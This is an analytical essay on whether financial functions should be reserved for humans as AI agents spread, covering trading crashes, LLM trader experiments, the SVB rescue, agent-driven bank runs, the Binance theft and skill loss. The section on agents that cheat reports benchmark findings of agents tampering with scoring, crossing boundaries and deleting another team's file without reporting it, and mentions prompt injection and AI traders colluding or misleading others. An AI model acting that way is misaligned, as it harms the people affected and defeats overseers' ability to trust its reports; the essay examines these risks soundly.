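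The futures fell by more than 5% in the four and a half minutes before 2:45:28, when the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Futures prices then began to recover, but many individual shares kept falling because firms that normally quote prices had withdrawn. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close, though it finished only about 3% down. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. US exchanges later adopted circuit breakers for individual shares.

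The crash is weaker evidence that machines herd than people often suppose. Danielsson and Uthemann attribute part of it to high-frequency programs that withdrew at the same time. But Kirilenko and colleagues, whose 2017 study they cite, found that high-frequency traders in the futures market kept to their usual trading pattern as prices fell. The seller's program could start the crash without other programs copying it, because it sold a large amount regardless of price.

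Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. When the market opened, that server ran old code that no longer kept track of which orders it had filled. While handling 212 customer orders, it sent millions of orders and made over four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Investors had to rescue the firm within a week.

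Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody had designed the emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the trading, engineers made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked. This is good evidence that monitoring can fail at machine speed, but it doesn't show that human approval would have worked. A person would have approved the 212 orders, because they were genuine and the error came afterwards. In the flash crash too, a person had chosen to start the selling program. In both cases the human decision came before the harm was visible. A limit on the firm's total position would probably have helped Knight more than human approval.

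### Experiments with AI traders

Handing trading to AI would increase herding, even without shared models, if AI traders copied the crowd more than people do. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve tested whether they do by having large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) repeat an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with financial professionals.

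In the original experiment, traders took turns to buy, sell or do nothing. The asset was worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader could see the earlier trades, which moved the price, and received a private hint about the asset's value that was right 70% of the time. Suppose the first two traders receive hints that the asset is worth 100, and buy. The price should rise to about 84, because two such hints imply about an 84% chance that the asset is worth 100. A third trader whose hint points to 0 should now value the asset at 70 and sell. A trader who copies the earlier buyers would buy anyway and overpay.

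Hansen and Lee found that the LLMs decided more rationally than people had. The LLMs herded less and relied mostly on their own information, as the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) also reports. Hansen and Lee could still induce them to herd by explicitly guiding them to maximise profit in settings where following others is profitable.

This result is evidence against the idea that AI traders are more prone to imitation. It is much less reassuring about shared models, because the experiment gave each trader a separate hint. Two funds that run the same model on the same news do not have separate hints, so they may sell together even if each ignores the other.

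*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that LLM traders usually kept prices near the asset's underlying value and seldom produced the booms and busts typical of human traders. But their final portfolios were more alike than people's, which suggests less variety in strategy. Such a market might be calmer on most days but have fewer buyers when the common strategy fails.

Later studies are less favourable to AI. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that LLM traders reproduced well-known human biases, which measurably affected market stability, and acted on their beliefs more consistently than ordinary investors. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes TwinMarket, a simulation of up to 1,000 AI investors in which optimism spread from one to another and created bubbles. *Machine Spirits* (2026) concludes that markets with LLM traders could behave in many different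 ways, so it is hard to know whether a bubble will arise.

These results are easier to reconcile if the agents' behaviour depends heavily on the model and its instructions. *Dissecting AI Trading* found the AI traders' thinking "highly programmable", and another study in the survey found that similar instructions produced correlated trading. A firm can therefore design its agent to herd less, but it cannot make other firms' agents differ from its own.

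Nobody yet has good evidence from live markets on whether similar AI agents would all sell at once. *Agentic Trading* (2026) calls this plausible but notes a lack of studies of the agents' effect on markets at scale. Economists already have ways to measure herding, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that had applied them to live trading by agents.

### Collusion between algorithms

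Algorithms can also learn to cooperate at others' expense. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple pricing programs could learn, without communicating, to keep prices high and to punish a rival that undercut them. Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found that AI speculators in a simulated financial market learned to trade less aggressively than they would under competition, which kept profits high and made prices less informative. In some conditions the speculators did this by retaliating against one that traded too much, and in others because each had learned to avoid aggressive trades after unlucky results.

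Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes newer research by Dou and Goldstein, in which informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports a simulation in which a trading program controlled an LLM that posted on a social network. The program learned to mislead a second trader that traded on the network's mood, and raised its own profit by about 50%.

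These are serious risks, but reserving trades for people would do little to reduce them. Collusion of this kind consists of many small trades that each look ordinary, and a person at one firm would see only that firm's trades. A regulator with data from every firm has a better chance of finding the pattern.

### What central banks are doing about it

The Bank of England has become more specific about these risks over the past year. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the UK financial system, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, though herding was a possible one (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In April 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, told the same parliamentary committee that the Bank's tests would focus on herding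 that could amplify selloffs (Insurance Journal, 2026). By June she was warning that trading agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison, and that this might require new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*).

Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in "Principals and Agents", a speech to a quantitative finance workshop (Bank of England, *Speeches*). He warned that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, meaning traders' willingness to buy and sell when others need to, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). Later that month the Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information, as Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial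 AI* (2026) reports. These warnings concern what could happen as use of agents grows, so they are compatible with Hall's earlier statement that there was no systemic risk yet.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are building a simulated market, announced in June (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). They will use it to compare LLM-based asset managers with ones that follow fixed rules, and to look for conditions that make their decisions more or less correlated. The plan also includes testing the agents under stress and trying ways to change their behaviour. The BIS has published the design but no results. The project could show whether shared models are as dangerous as the arithmetic suggests, but it will offer little evidence about payments or defaults because it concerns the choice of investments.

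### People herd, and most trades can be offset

A fair comparison has to include the crises that occur when people make the decisions. Danielsson and Uthemann trace modern financial crises back to 1763, long before computers. In September 2022, UK pension funds with similar borrowing arrangements had to sell government bonds at the same time, and the Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds to stop the spiral of forced sales. The funds sold because they faced the same calls for collateral, not because their managers had lost their judgement, and a person approving each sale would have faced those calls too.

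Irreversibility is also less common than the argument implies. A fund that sells shares by mistake can usually buy them back, losing the difference in price plus costs. The loss may be enormous, as it was for Knight, but the firm can limit it in advance. Exchanges can also cancel plainly erroneous trades. They did so after the flash crash, but after Knight's errors they cancelled trades in only a few of the affected stocks.

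Buying shares back does not reverse all the effects of selling them. If the sale pushed prices down, other investors may have had to provide more collateral and sell shares themselves. Many trades that could each be reversed can therefore have irreversible effects together, which is the best reason to worry about herding. But it is a weak reason to require human approval for each trade, because no single trade causes the damage and the person approving it cannot see the others.

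Unlike a trade, a settled CHAPS payment cannot be offset with an opposite trade. Declaring a clearing member in default is almost as hard to reverse. The central counterparty could in theory admit its mistake, but other firms will have cut off the member within minutes, and the member may not survive.

### Where the argument applies

The case for reserving a function for humans depends on whether its actions can wait for a person and whether anyone can reverse them. The table below applies both tests.

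| Action | Can it wait for a person? | Can anyone reverse it? | Does the argument support reservation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary order on an exchange | Often not | Usually, with an opposite trade | No |
| Selling a large part of a portfolio | Usually for minutes or longer | Partly, but other investors may already have had to sell | Weakly |
| Holding back payments when cash is short | Usually | Yes, until the system closes | Weakly |
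| Releasing a large payment to a new recipient | Usually, until the system closes | Only if the recipient or a court returns the money | Yes |
| Declaring a clearing member in default | For a short time, if software limits new exposure meanwhile | Hardly | Yes |

The case for requiring human approval is therefore strongest where AI's speed is least valuable. A bank loses little if a £50 million payment waits ten minutes for approval, but a market maker would have to stop trading if a person had to approve every quote. For fast trading, Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues that AI agents can learn how people think while people may be unable to anticipate the agents, and he recommends segmented markets that preserve a human fallback. That would protect part of the market without requiring a person to approve each trade.

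Similarity also affects how a bank should check a large payment. Suppose twenty banks use the same agent, and an error corrupts the list of account details it relies on. If employees at each bank checked their payments against that list, they would approve the wrong transfers. An employee who phoned the recipient, using a number from the bank's own records, would probably catch the error before the payment became final.

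## Why crisis decisions are said to need human judgement

Officials deciding whether to rescue a failing bank cannot resolve their doubts with a phone call, as a bank employee can by checking a payment's account details with the recipient. They do not know how far the trouble will spread, and they will never learn what would have happened if they had decided differently.

Supporters of reserving crisis decisions for people make two separate arguments. The argument from knowledge is that AI has too few past crises to learn from and no fixed aim to pursue. The argument from legitimacy is that a crisis decision makes some people pay for other people's losses, so someone with a public mandate should make it and answer for it. The first argument could fail if AI improves, but it is less clear that the second could.

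### Too few crises to learn from

Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, expect AI to do well in the everyday supervision of banks because data on fraud and routine risk management are plentiful, the rules rarely change while someone is applying them, and most mistakes do little harm. None of these conditions holds in a systemic crisis. Citing a database by Luc Laeven and Fabián Valencia, they report that a typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, is in a systemic crisis one year in 43.

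Even combined, countries' records give a model few crises to learn from, whereas a fraud model can learn from millions of payments. Fifty years of data from the OECD's 38 members would contain about 44 crisis years at that rate. Many of these would belong to the crisis of 2007 to 2009, so the number of independent cases is much smaller.

Warnings are also unreliable when crises are rare. Suppose an AI flags 95% of crisis years and wrongly flags 5% of calm ones. In 1,000 years of data from various countries, 23 of them crisis years, it would flag about 22 crisis years and 49 calm years, so more than two-thirds of its warnings would be false. But a human forecaster with the same accuracy would give as many false alarms, so this is no reason to prefer people.

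Crises also differ in where they start, though Danielsson and Uthemann think that all of them come from heavy borrowing, a rush for safety under stress, and a system too opaque for firms to trust one another. The 2008 crisis started with risky American mortgages that banks had packaged into complex securities, and the authorities realised only afterwards which data would have warned them. No single authority could see the whole market for these securities, because each held its data separately and shared little.

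Human officials face the same barriers, but in a severe crisis ministers, central bankers, supervisors and the affected firms meet and tell one another things that were confidential or that nobody had written down. An AI would know these things only if someone told it, but officials could do so.

Danielsson has kept to this view as AI has improved. The lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* (Danielsson, 2026) call the problem "wrong-way risk". People come to trust AI because it performs well in normal times, and then rely on it in extreme events, about which it has learned the least.

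This argument is strongest against a system that learns only from statistics on past crises. Today's large language models are also trained on banking law, economic history and the memoirs of central bankers, and most officials learn about crises from such texts too. Danielsson and Uthemann's own example of human creativity is Sweden's 1992 rescue, in which the authorities separated the banks' bad loans from the good ones. Mellon Bank in Pittsburgh had done much the same with its own loans in 1988. An AI trained on such a wide range of texts might be good at finding precedents like that.

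Nobody can establish beforehand how well an AI would handle a crisis. Tests on past crises are weak evidence, because the AI's training data includes their outcomes, and new crises are too infrequent to provide enough decisions for a comparison. If an AI made the right decision 90% of the time and officials 70% of the time, a standard statistical test would need about 60 decisions by each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Officials have no such record either, since few have handled a systemic crisis.

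Reliance on the same AI models is one reason to favour human judgement. Danielsson expects the authorities to use the same few models as the firms they supervise, so nobody would see a danger that those models miss. When every institution reports the same reassuring picture, officials may treat the agreement as evidence that the picture is right. Officials who reach their own view first are more likely to notice something different, although they also tend to have similar training and read the same reports.

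### Aims that change during a crisis

An AI also needs an objective, and that objective can leave out constraints that people take for granted. Danielsson and Uthemann give the example of EURISKO, a 1980s program that won a naval war game by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of the fleet could manoeuvre. Nobody had prohibited this because a human admiral would not need to be told. Similarly, an AI told to minimise the cost of a bank failure to the deposit insurance fund might close a bank the day before thousands of companies were due to pay their staff through it.

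Officials could add a rule about payday, but they cannot list every such case. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that authorities can state only very general aims in advance, such as preventing the failure of banks that the financial system depends on. What such an aim requires depends on facts and interests that emerge during the crisis.

In March 2023 authorities in two countries changed course within days. On Friday 10 March the Bank of England said it intended to put the UK arm of Silicon Valley Bank into insolvency unless it received meaningful new information, and that the UK arm performed no critical functions for the financial system. By Monday morning it had instead sold the UK arm to HSBC for £1, protecting all depositors. A week later the Swiss government issued an emergency ordinance letting UBS take over Credit Suisse without a vote by either bank's shareholders.

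Danielsson and Uthemann cite the Swiss rescue as a case in which existing law blocked the solution the authorities wanted. An AI that treated the law as it stood on Friday as fixed would have ruled out the deal reached on Sunday. It could have found the deal if it had treated the law as open to change, but few people would want a machine to decide when a country should set aside shareholders' rights.

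The difficulty does not apply to every failing bank. In the keynote speech *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Danielsson (2023) says that when a small bank fails, the aims are clear and mostly a single authority is in charge. The United States alone has had more than 500 bank failures since 2008, nearly all of them small, so an AI could learn a good deal about selling a small bank over a weekend. When a large bank fails, Danielsson says, comparable cases are rare, the aims are complex and it is often unclear who is responsible.

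Even in a large bank's crisis, officials could tell an AI whenever their aims changed, and it might then adapt faster than they do. But it would still lack the legitimate authority to change those aims itself.

### Who may decide that others lose money

Danielsson and Uthemann argue that when the authorities have to change or bypass the law, or move large sums from one group to another, political leaders take charge because only they have the necessary legitimacy. Legislators in the US, the UK and the European Union have already written a version of this principle into law by specifying who has to agree to a crisis decision.

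| Decision | Who decides | Who else is involved |
|---|---|---|
| US emergency lending under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act | At least five members of the Federal Reserve Board | The Treasury Secretary must approve in advance |
| US systemic risk exception for a failed bank | The Treasury Secretary, after consulting the President | Two-thirds of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board must recommend it in writing |
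| UK resolution under the Banking Act 2009 | The Prudential Regulation Authority decides whether the bank is failing, and the Bank of England decides whether and how to resolve it | The Treasury must consent if public money is at risk |
| EU resolution of a large euro-area bank | The European Central Bank normally declares the bank failing, and the Single Resolution Board adopts a plan | The European Commission has 24 hours to endorse the plan or object, and national ministers can object on limited grounds |

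Section 13(3) allows the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to lend beyond its usual borrowers in "unusual and exigent circumstances". The systemic risk exception applies to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits of up to $250,000 and handles failed banks. The FDIC must normally use the method that costs its insurance fund least, which often leaves larger depositors with losses. The exception lets it use another method, but according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), this requires a finding that the cheapest method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. The Treasury Secretary must document the decision, and other banks must repay any loss to the fund through a special charge.

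Both American rules are reservations in the full sense, although legislators wrote them without AI in mind. An AI could not take over these votes unless Congress changed the law. Even when an emergency is too sudden for the Fed to reach five governors, the rule for emergency lending requires a unanimous vote of those available, and there must be at least two.

Congress narrowed both powers after the 2008 crisis. The Fed had used section 13(3) to rescue the insurer AIG, and the FDIC had used the exception to guarantee new debt across the banking system. Officials had to explain these decisions, and in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 Congress required the Treasury's approval for emergency lending, banned lending designed to rescue a single firm, and limited the exception to banks that have already failed.

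The EU's Court of Justice has been more explicit about who may exercise discretion. In 2024 it ruled on the Single Resolution Board's 2017 sale of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, to Santander for €1. It held that the Board's plan became binding only when the European Commission endorsed it. Under long-standing case law, EU institutions may give an agency clearly defined executive tasks but not wide discretion over policy. The court was not considering AI, but by the same reasoning, software could apply a fixed formula, while an AI agent that chooses which creditors lose money would be harder to justify.

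### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served mainly technology companies and the funds that invest in them, and held about $175 billion of deposits at the end of 2022. More than 90% of this money was uninsured, because most customers were companies with balances far above the FDIC's $250,000 limit. The bank had bought long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On Wednesday 8 March 2023, it announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital.

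Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew $42 billion on the Thursday and tried to withdraw another $100 billion on the Friday, according to WISH-TV's *Six takeaways from the Senate hearing on recent bank failures*. Together that was about four-fifths of the bank's deposits. California's banking regulator closed the bank on Friday morning, before customers could withdraw most of the $100 billion. Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, lost about $17 billion in deposits over ten days in 2008.

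Claims Journal's *Many to Blame for Silicon Valley Bank Failure, Fed Official Tells Congress* (2023) reports that Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that Fed staff worked with SVB through Thursday afternoon, that evening and the next morning to pledge as much collateral as they could. The collateral was meant to let the bank borrow more cash from the Fed's ordinary lending facility, which needs no Board vote. The slow part was moving and checking the bank's assets. Better software could have sped that up, and a rule reserving crisis decisions for people would not have prevented its use.

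The FDIC at first followed its normal rule. On Friday it announced that insured depositors would have their money by Monday, while uninsured depositors would receive part of theirs within a week and a certificate for the rest. That day, customers withdrew about a fifth of the deposits at Signature Bank in New York within hours. On Saturday, while banks were closed, USDC, a digital currency meant to be worth exactly one dollar, fell below 90 cents because its issuer had $3.3 billion at Silicon Valley Bank.

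On Sunday 12 March the boards of the FDIC and the Fed voted unanimously to recommend the systemic risk exception for both banks. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen approved it after consulting President Biden. The Fed also used section 13(3) to set up a programme that lent to other banks against the face value of their bonds. Under the voting rules, at least ten people had to agree to these measures: four of the FDIC's five directors, five of the six governors then in office, and Yellen. The authorities announced the measures that evening, a little over two days after SVB closed.

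The officials had to forecast how far the run would spread and choose who would pay. Many of the uninsured depositors were companies that might have been unable to pay their staff and suppliers, as American Banker notes. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2024) put the projected cost of the guarantee at $16.3 billion. Other banks paid this money, which those depositors would otherwise have lost. Even a perfect forecast of the run would not have settled whether a bank in Ohio should cover the deposits of a technology company in California.

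The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, found that most financial conditions appeared to stabilise by the end of the month and that the decision probably helped prevent further instability, though nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

Officials had performed much worse before the run. In mid-February, Fed staff briefed the governors on how rising interest rates were hurting banks, and mentioned SVB in particular. Yet Barr said the full extent of SVB's weakness was not apparent until the run began, according to Fox Business' *Silicon Valley Bank*. He later told a House committee that supervisors and the regulatory system had failed, along with the bank's managers, Bloomberg's *US Regulators Face Tough Questions on SVB, Signature Bank Failures* (2023) reports. GAO (2024) found that the Fed lacked enforceable rules on how banks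 govern themselves and manage risk, which may have delayed stronger action.

One objection is that people also prepare for the last crisis, which Bossone concedes while proposing to keep crisis management in human hands. The Fed's stress tests support this objection. Their main scenarios for 2022 and 2023 combined a severe recession with falling interest rates, much as in 2008. Rising rates ruined SVB, which was not yet subject to those tests.

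SVB is therefore a poor example of an unforeseeable danger. Its published accounts showed the losses on its bonds, and an AI that compared every bank's bond losses with its uninsured deposits might have given a stronger warning than the supervisors did. This is a good reason to use AI to monitor banks, but it is weaker evidence about who should decide once a run has started, since the officials' worst mistakes came before it.

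### When a run is faster than a meeting

The officials had a weekend to decide about SVB's depositors, but a run driven by AI agents might leave them less than an afternoon. In a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, Barr, now a Fed governor, warned that agents might detect signs of strain, or a better interest rate elsewhere, and move customers' deposits automatically, as EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports. A run could then take minutes, according to *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026) in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報.

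If AI agents had managed a fifth of SVB's deposits and all reacted to Wednesday's announcement, they could have requested $35 billion in withdrawals within minutes. Customers acting for themselves took most of a day to withdraw $42 billion. Danielsson's slides suggest that in a wider crisis, AI agents would react within seconds, while the official response would take days to weeks.

There is no evidence yet that AI agents have caused a bank run. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reports that an agent such as Meta's Muse is unlikely to empty people's accounts any time soon, because of technical hurdles and customers' inertia. Inertia may be weaker protection against a run by companies, which made up most of SVB's customers, because companies have more to lose and often employ people to manage their cash. Companies would still have to connect their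 accounts to an agent and allow it to move large sums without asking.

Barr reported that large banks had found agents trying to act in retail accounts without proof that the customer had authorised them, an early sign of trouble. According to 信報, he called for checks that a customer has explicitly agreed to a specific action, and for technical limits on what agents can do. These measures would slow depositors' agents and give officials more time.

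If officials cannot act in time, the losses fall on the depositors who are slowest to withdraw. Suppose a failing bank owes $100 billion to uninsured depositors and can pay only $90 billion. If nobody runs, each depositor loses 10%. If agents withdraw $60 billion before the bank closes, the remaining depositors lose $10 billion of their $40 billion, or 25%. Nobody with a mandate has decided that customers without an agent should lose more, so a slow human decision can undermine the legitimacy that human judgement is meant to provide.

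It would help to separate stopping a run from deciding who bears the losses. In Silicon Valley Bank's case, a single state regulator closed the bank on a Friday morning, which kept most of the remaining money in place while the boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve and the Treasury considered what to do with it. An authority could let software pause withdrawals in minutes and still have people decide how to allocate losses. However, a pause at one bank can frighten depositors elsewhere, as happened at Signature Bank within hours, so officials might have to decide about several banks at once.

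Officials can also vote on a response before a crisis. The Fed's governors approved the terms of the programme they set up that Sunday, and staff then lent to any eligible bank that applied, without a vote by the governors on each loan. A board could approve similar terms in advance, to take effect if withdrawals passed a certain level. People with a mandate would have chosen the policy, but nobody would decide at the time whether it suited that crisis.

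### If AI judged better than officials

A board could comply with every voting rule in the table and still let an AI in effect decide, by approving whatever it recommended. Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that authorities can keep AI in a purely advisory role for long. They write that as officials come to trust and depend on it, "there may be no alternative to accepting its advice".

Board members can reasonably follow advice, as the governors who voted on SVB did when they relied on their staff rather than personally analysing every regional bank's deposits. Legitimacy depends on whether a board member can explain to Congress why other banks should pay for SVB's depositors. She can defend a decision based on an AI's advice as well as one based on a staff memo if she understands and accepts the AI's reasons. Telling Congress only that the AI is usually right would explain why she trusts it,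 but not why those depositors deserved protection.

Suppose the AI does forecast better than any official. A guarantee would cost $16 billion. Without it, there is some chance of a wider crisis costing $500 billion. Going by average cost alone, the guarantee is worthwhile if that chance is above 3.2%. Officials think the chance is between 1% and 10%, a range too wide to show whether the guarantee is worthwhile. The AI's estimate is 2%, and its estimates have proved reliable.

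The officials should accept the AI's 2% figure, but they could still reasonably choose the guarantee because they give extra weight to avoiding a disaster, or think it unfair for employees to go unpaid because of a bank's mistake. If the figure were 5%, they could reasonably refuse the guarantee if they thought that rescuing large depositors would encourage other companies to ignore the risks their banks take. The AI has greatly improved one number in the decision, but that number doesn't determine how much weight each group's losses should have.

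A critic could reply that legislators should set those weights in advance and let the AI apply them. This is a good answer for small banks, and Congress has already done something similar by telling the FDIC to choose the cheapest method. But Congress also created the systemic risk exception, because it expected some cases where the cheapest method would be wrong and could not describe them all beforehand. The argument from legitimacy therefore depends on the claim that society has not settled its aims before the crisis, and an AI with ample data and excellent judgement of the facts would not change that.

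An AI might eventually become better than people at dividing losses too, for example by predicting which division the public would accept after careful thought. Legislators already give power to unelected central bankers, partly because they expect them to judge better than politicians. They appoint those officials for fixed terms, question them in hearings and can rewrite their mandate. A legislature could in principle authorise an AI on similar terms and make a named official answer for it. The argument from legitimacy can't rule this out, but it does count against an AI gaining the same power without such a law, through a board's habit of approving its recommendations.

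Congress could discourage that habit by requiring the board to publish the AI's recommendation alongside each member's vote and reasons. Members would have to explain their decisions whether they overruled a reliable forecast or had approved every recommendation for years.

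## Security, lost skills and the power to take back control

Another argument for reservation is that people should keep certain functions so that they can correct or stop AI later. This applies even where AI decides well today. A legislature that allowed an AI to make crisis decisions could later repeal the law, but that would achieve little if people no longer knew how to do the work, or if hackers had taken over the AI in the meantime.

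The argument combines three worries, which do not all call for the same remedy. An AI that can move money is a target for thieves and may misbehave. People who stop doing a job may lose the ability to resume it. And because whoever controls money controls resources, many delegations that each make sense could together leave people with little influence.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) gives the company's account. Over several months the hackers tricked employees with malicious software and fake job interviews, and spread from one engineer's computer to others. They then used stolen credentials and Binance's own transfer service to send out almost $400 million. Most of the money left after Binance had noticed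 the theft and begun to investigate. Binance worked with other platforms to freeze about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. The FBI holds North Korea responsible (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*), and North Korea denies it.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says the hackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help them reach two more engineers' computers. He thinks this was the only new element of the attack, and said of the other steps that "none of it required a model".

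Others give AI a larger role. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that AI is making hacking "so much easier now", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). Roberts expects AI to make such thefts much worse soon (*Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, 2026). These views are compatible with Segal's, since he was describing one theft and they were describing a trend. Segal and Zhao both have something to gain, because Segal sells security software and Zhao may rather blame a new technology than the controls at the exchange he founded.

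The theft is weak evidence about AI agents with authority over payments, because the hackers used the AI tool only on the way to the system that moved the money. It does show that thieves will use a company's AI tools if they can. If the hijacked tool could have released transfers by itself, the hackers would have needed fewer steps.

Human approval helps against a hijacked agent only if the approver has a separate source of information. Suppose in a given year hackers have a 5% chance of hijacking a bank's payments agent and a 20% chance of deceiving the employee who approves its largest transfers. If the two are independent, the chance that both happen is 1%. If the employee relies on the agent's own description of each payment, hijacking the agent may also deceive the employee, which would raise the chance of both to nearly 5%.

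This has already happened without AI. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, which required several people to approve large transfers. The hackers had altered what the approvers saw on their screens, so the approvers signed what looked like a routine transaction.

People can also be the easier target. In 2025 the exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed customer-support workers to hand over customers' data. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with AI-generated imitations of senior colleagues. As AI makes such deception easier to carry out, the 20% in the example could rise.

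The security argument therefore supports an independent check on large irreversible payments. A person could provide it, as could a second program from another supplier with its own list of approved accounts. Hackers must deceive the human approver at each bank separately, whereas they may be able to exploit a flaw in a widely used program at every bank that uses it. It makes sense to require people working on a separate system to release the largest payments to new recipients, and to add the second program as a further check.

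### Agents that cheat

An agent may also misbehave when nobody has attacked it. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the system that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

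| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The test is small, so the ranking at the top is uncertain. The range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the general finding official support, reporting cheating in all of the institute's own capability evaluations.

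In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A bank's agent told to save cash might similarly cancel a payment that another department had promised to a customer. The percentages do not show how often this would happen at a bank, where tasks, permissions and checks differ from those in the test.

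A bank needs more than one score to choose the safest model, because an agent that rarely cheats may still be vulnerable to attack. Gray Swan also measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an invoice. Google's newest models were among the strongest on that test, but they cheated more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

Cheating may become rarer, as Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less often than Claude Opus 5. If that continues, misbehaviour will become a weaker reason to reserve functions for people. But the risk of hijacking may not fall, because attackers improve too. For now, even the best model cheats often enough to give good reason not to let an agent both prepare and release a very large payment.

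### What happens to skills that people stop using

The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. They used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

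Before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they began using it, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per patient hardly changed.

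The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed over those months. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, names seasonal variation and a different mix of patients as possible explanations, and found no other study with direct evidence of such a decline. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill after an average of 28 years' experience. The doctors may instead have become less attentive on days without AI, which would be easier to correct.

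A later trial in Norway found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of patients in whom a doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
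|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after the AI was removed differed significantly from those at the start, but the trial could have missed a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The two studies do not settle whether a few months of AI assistance damages a skill.

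Aviation provides evidence on longer reliance on automation. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

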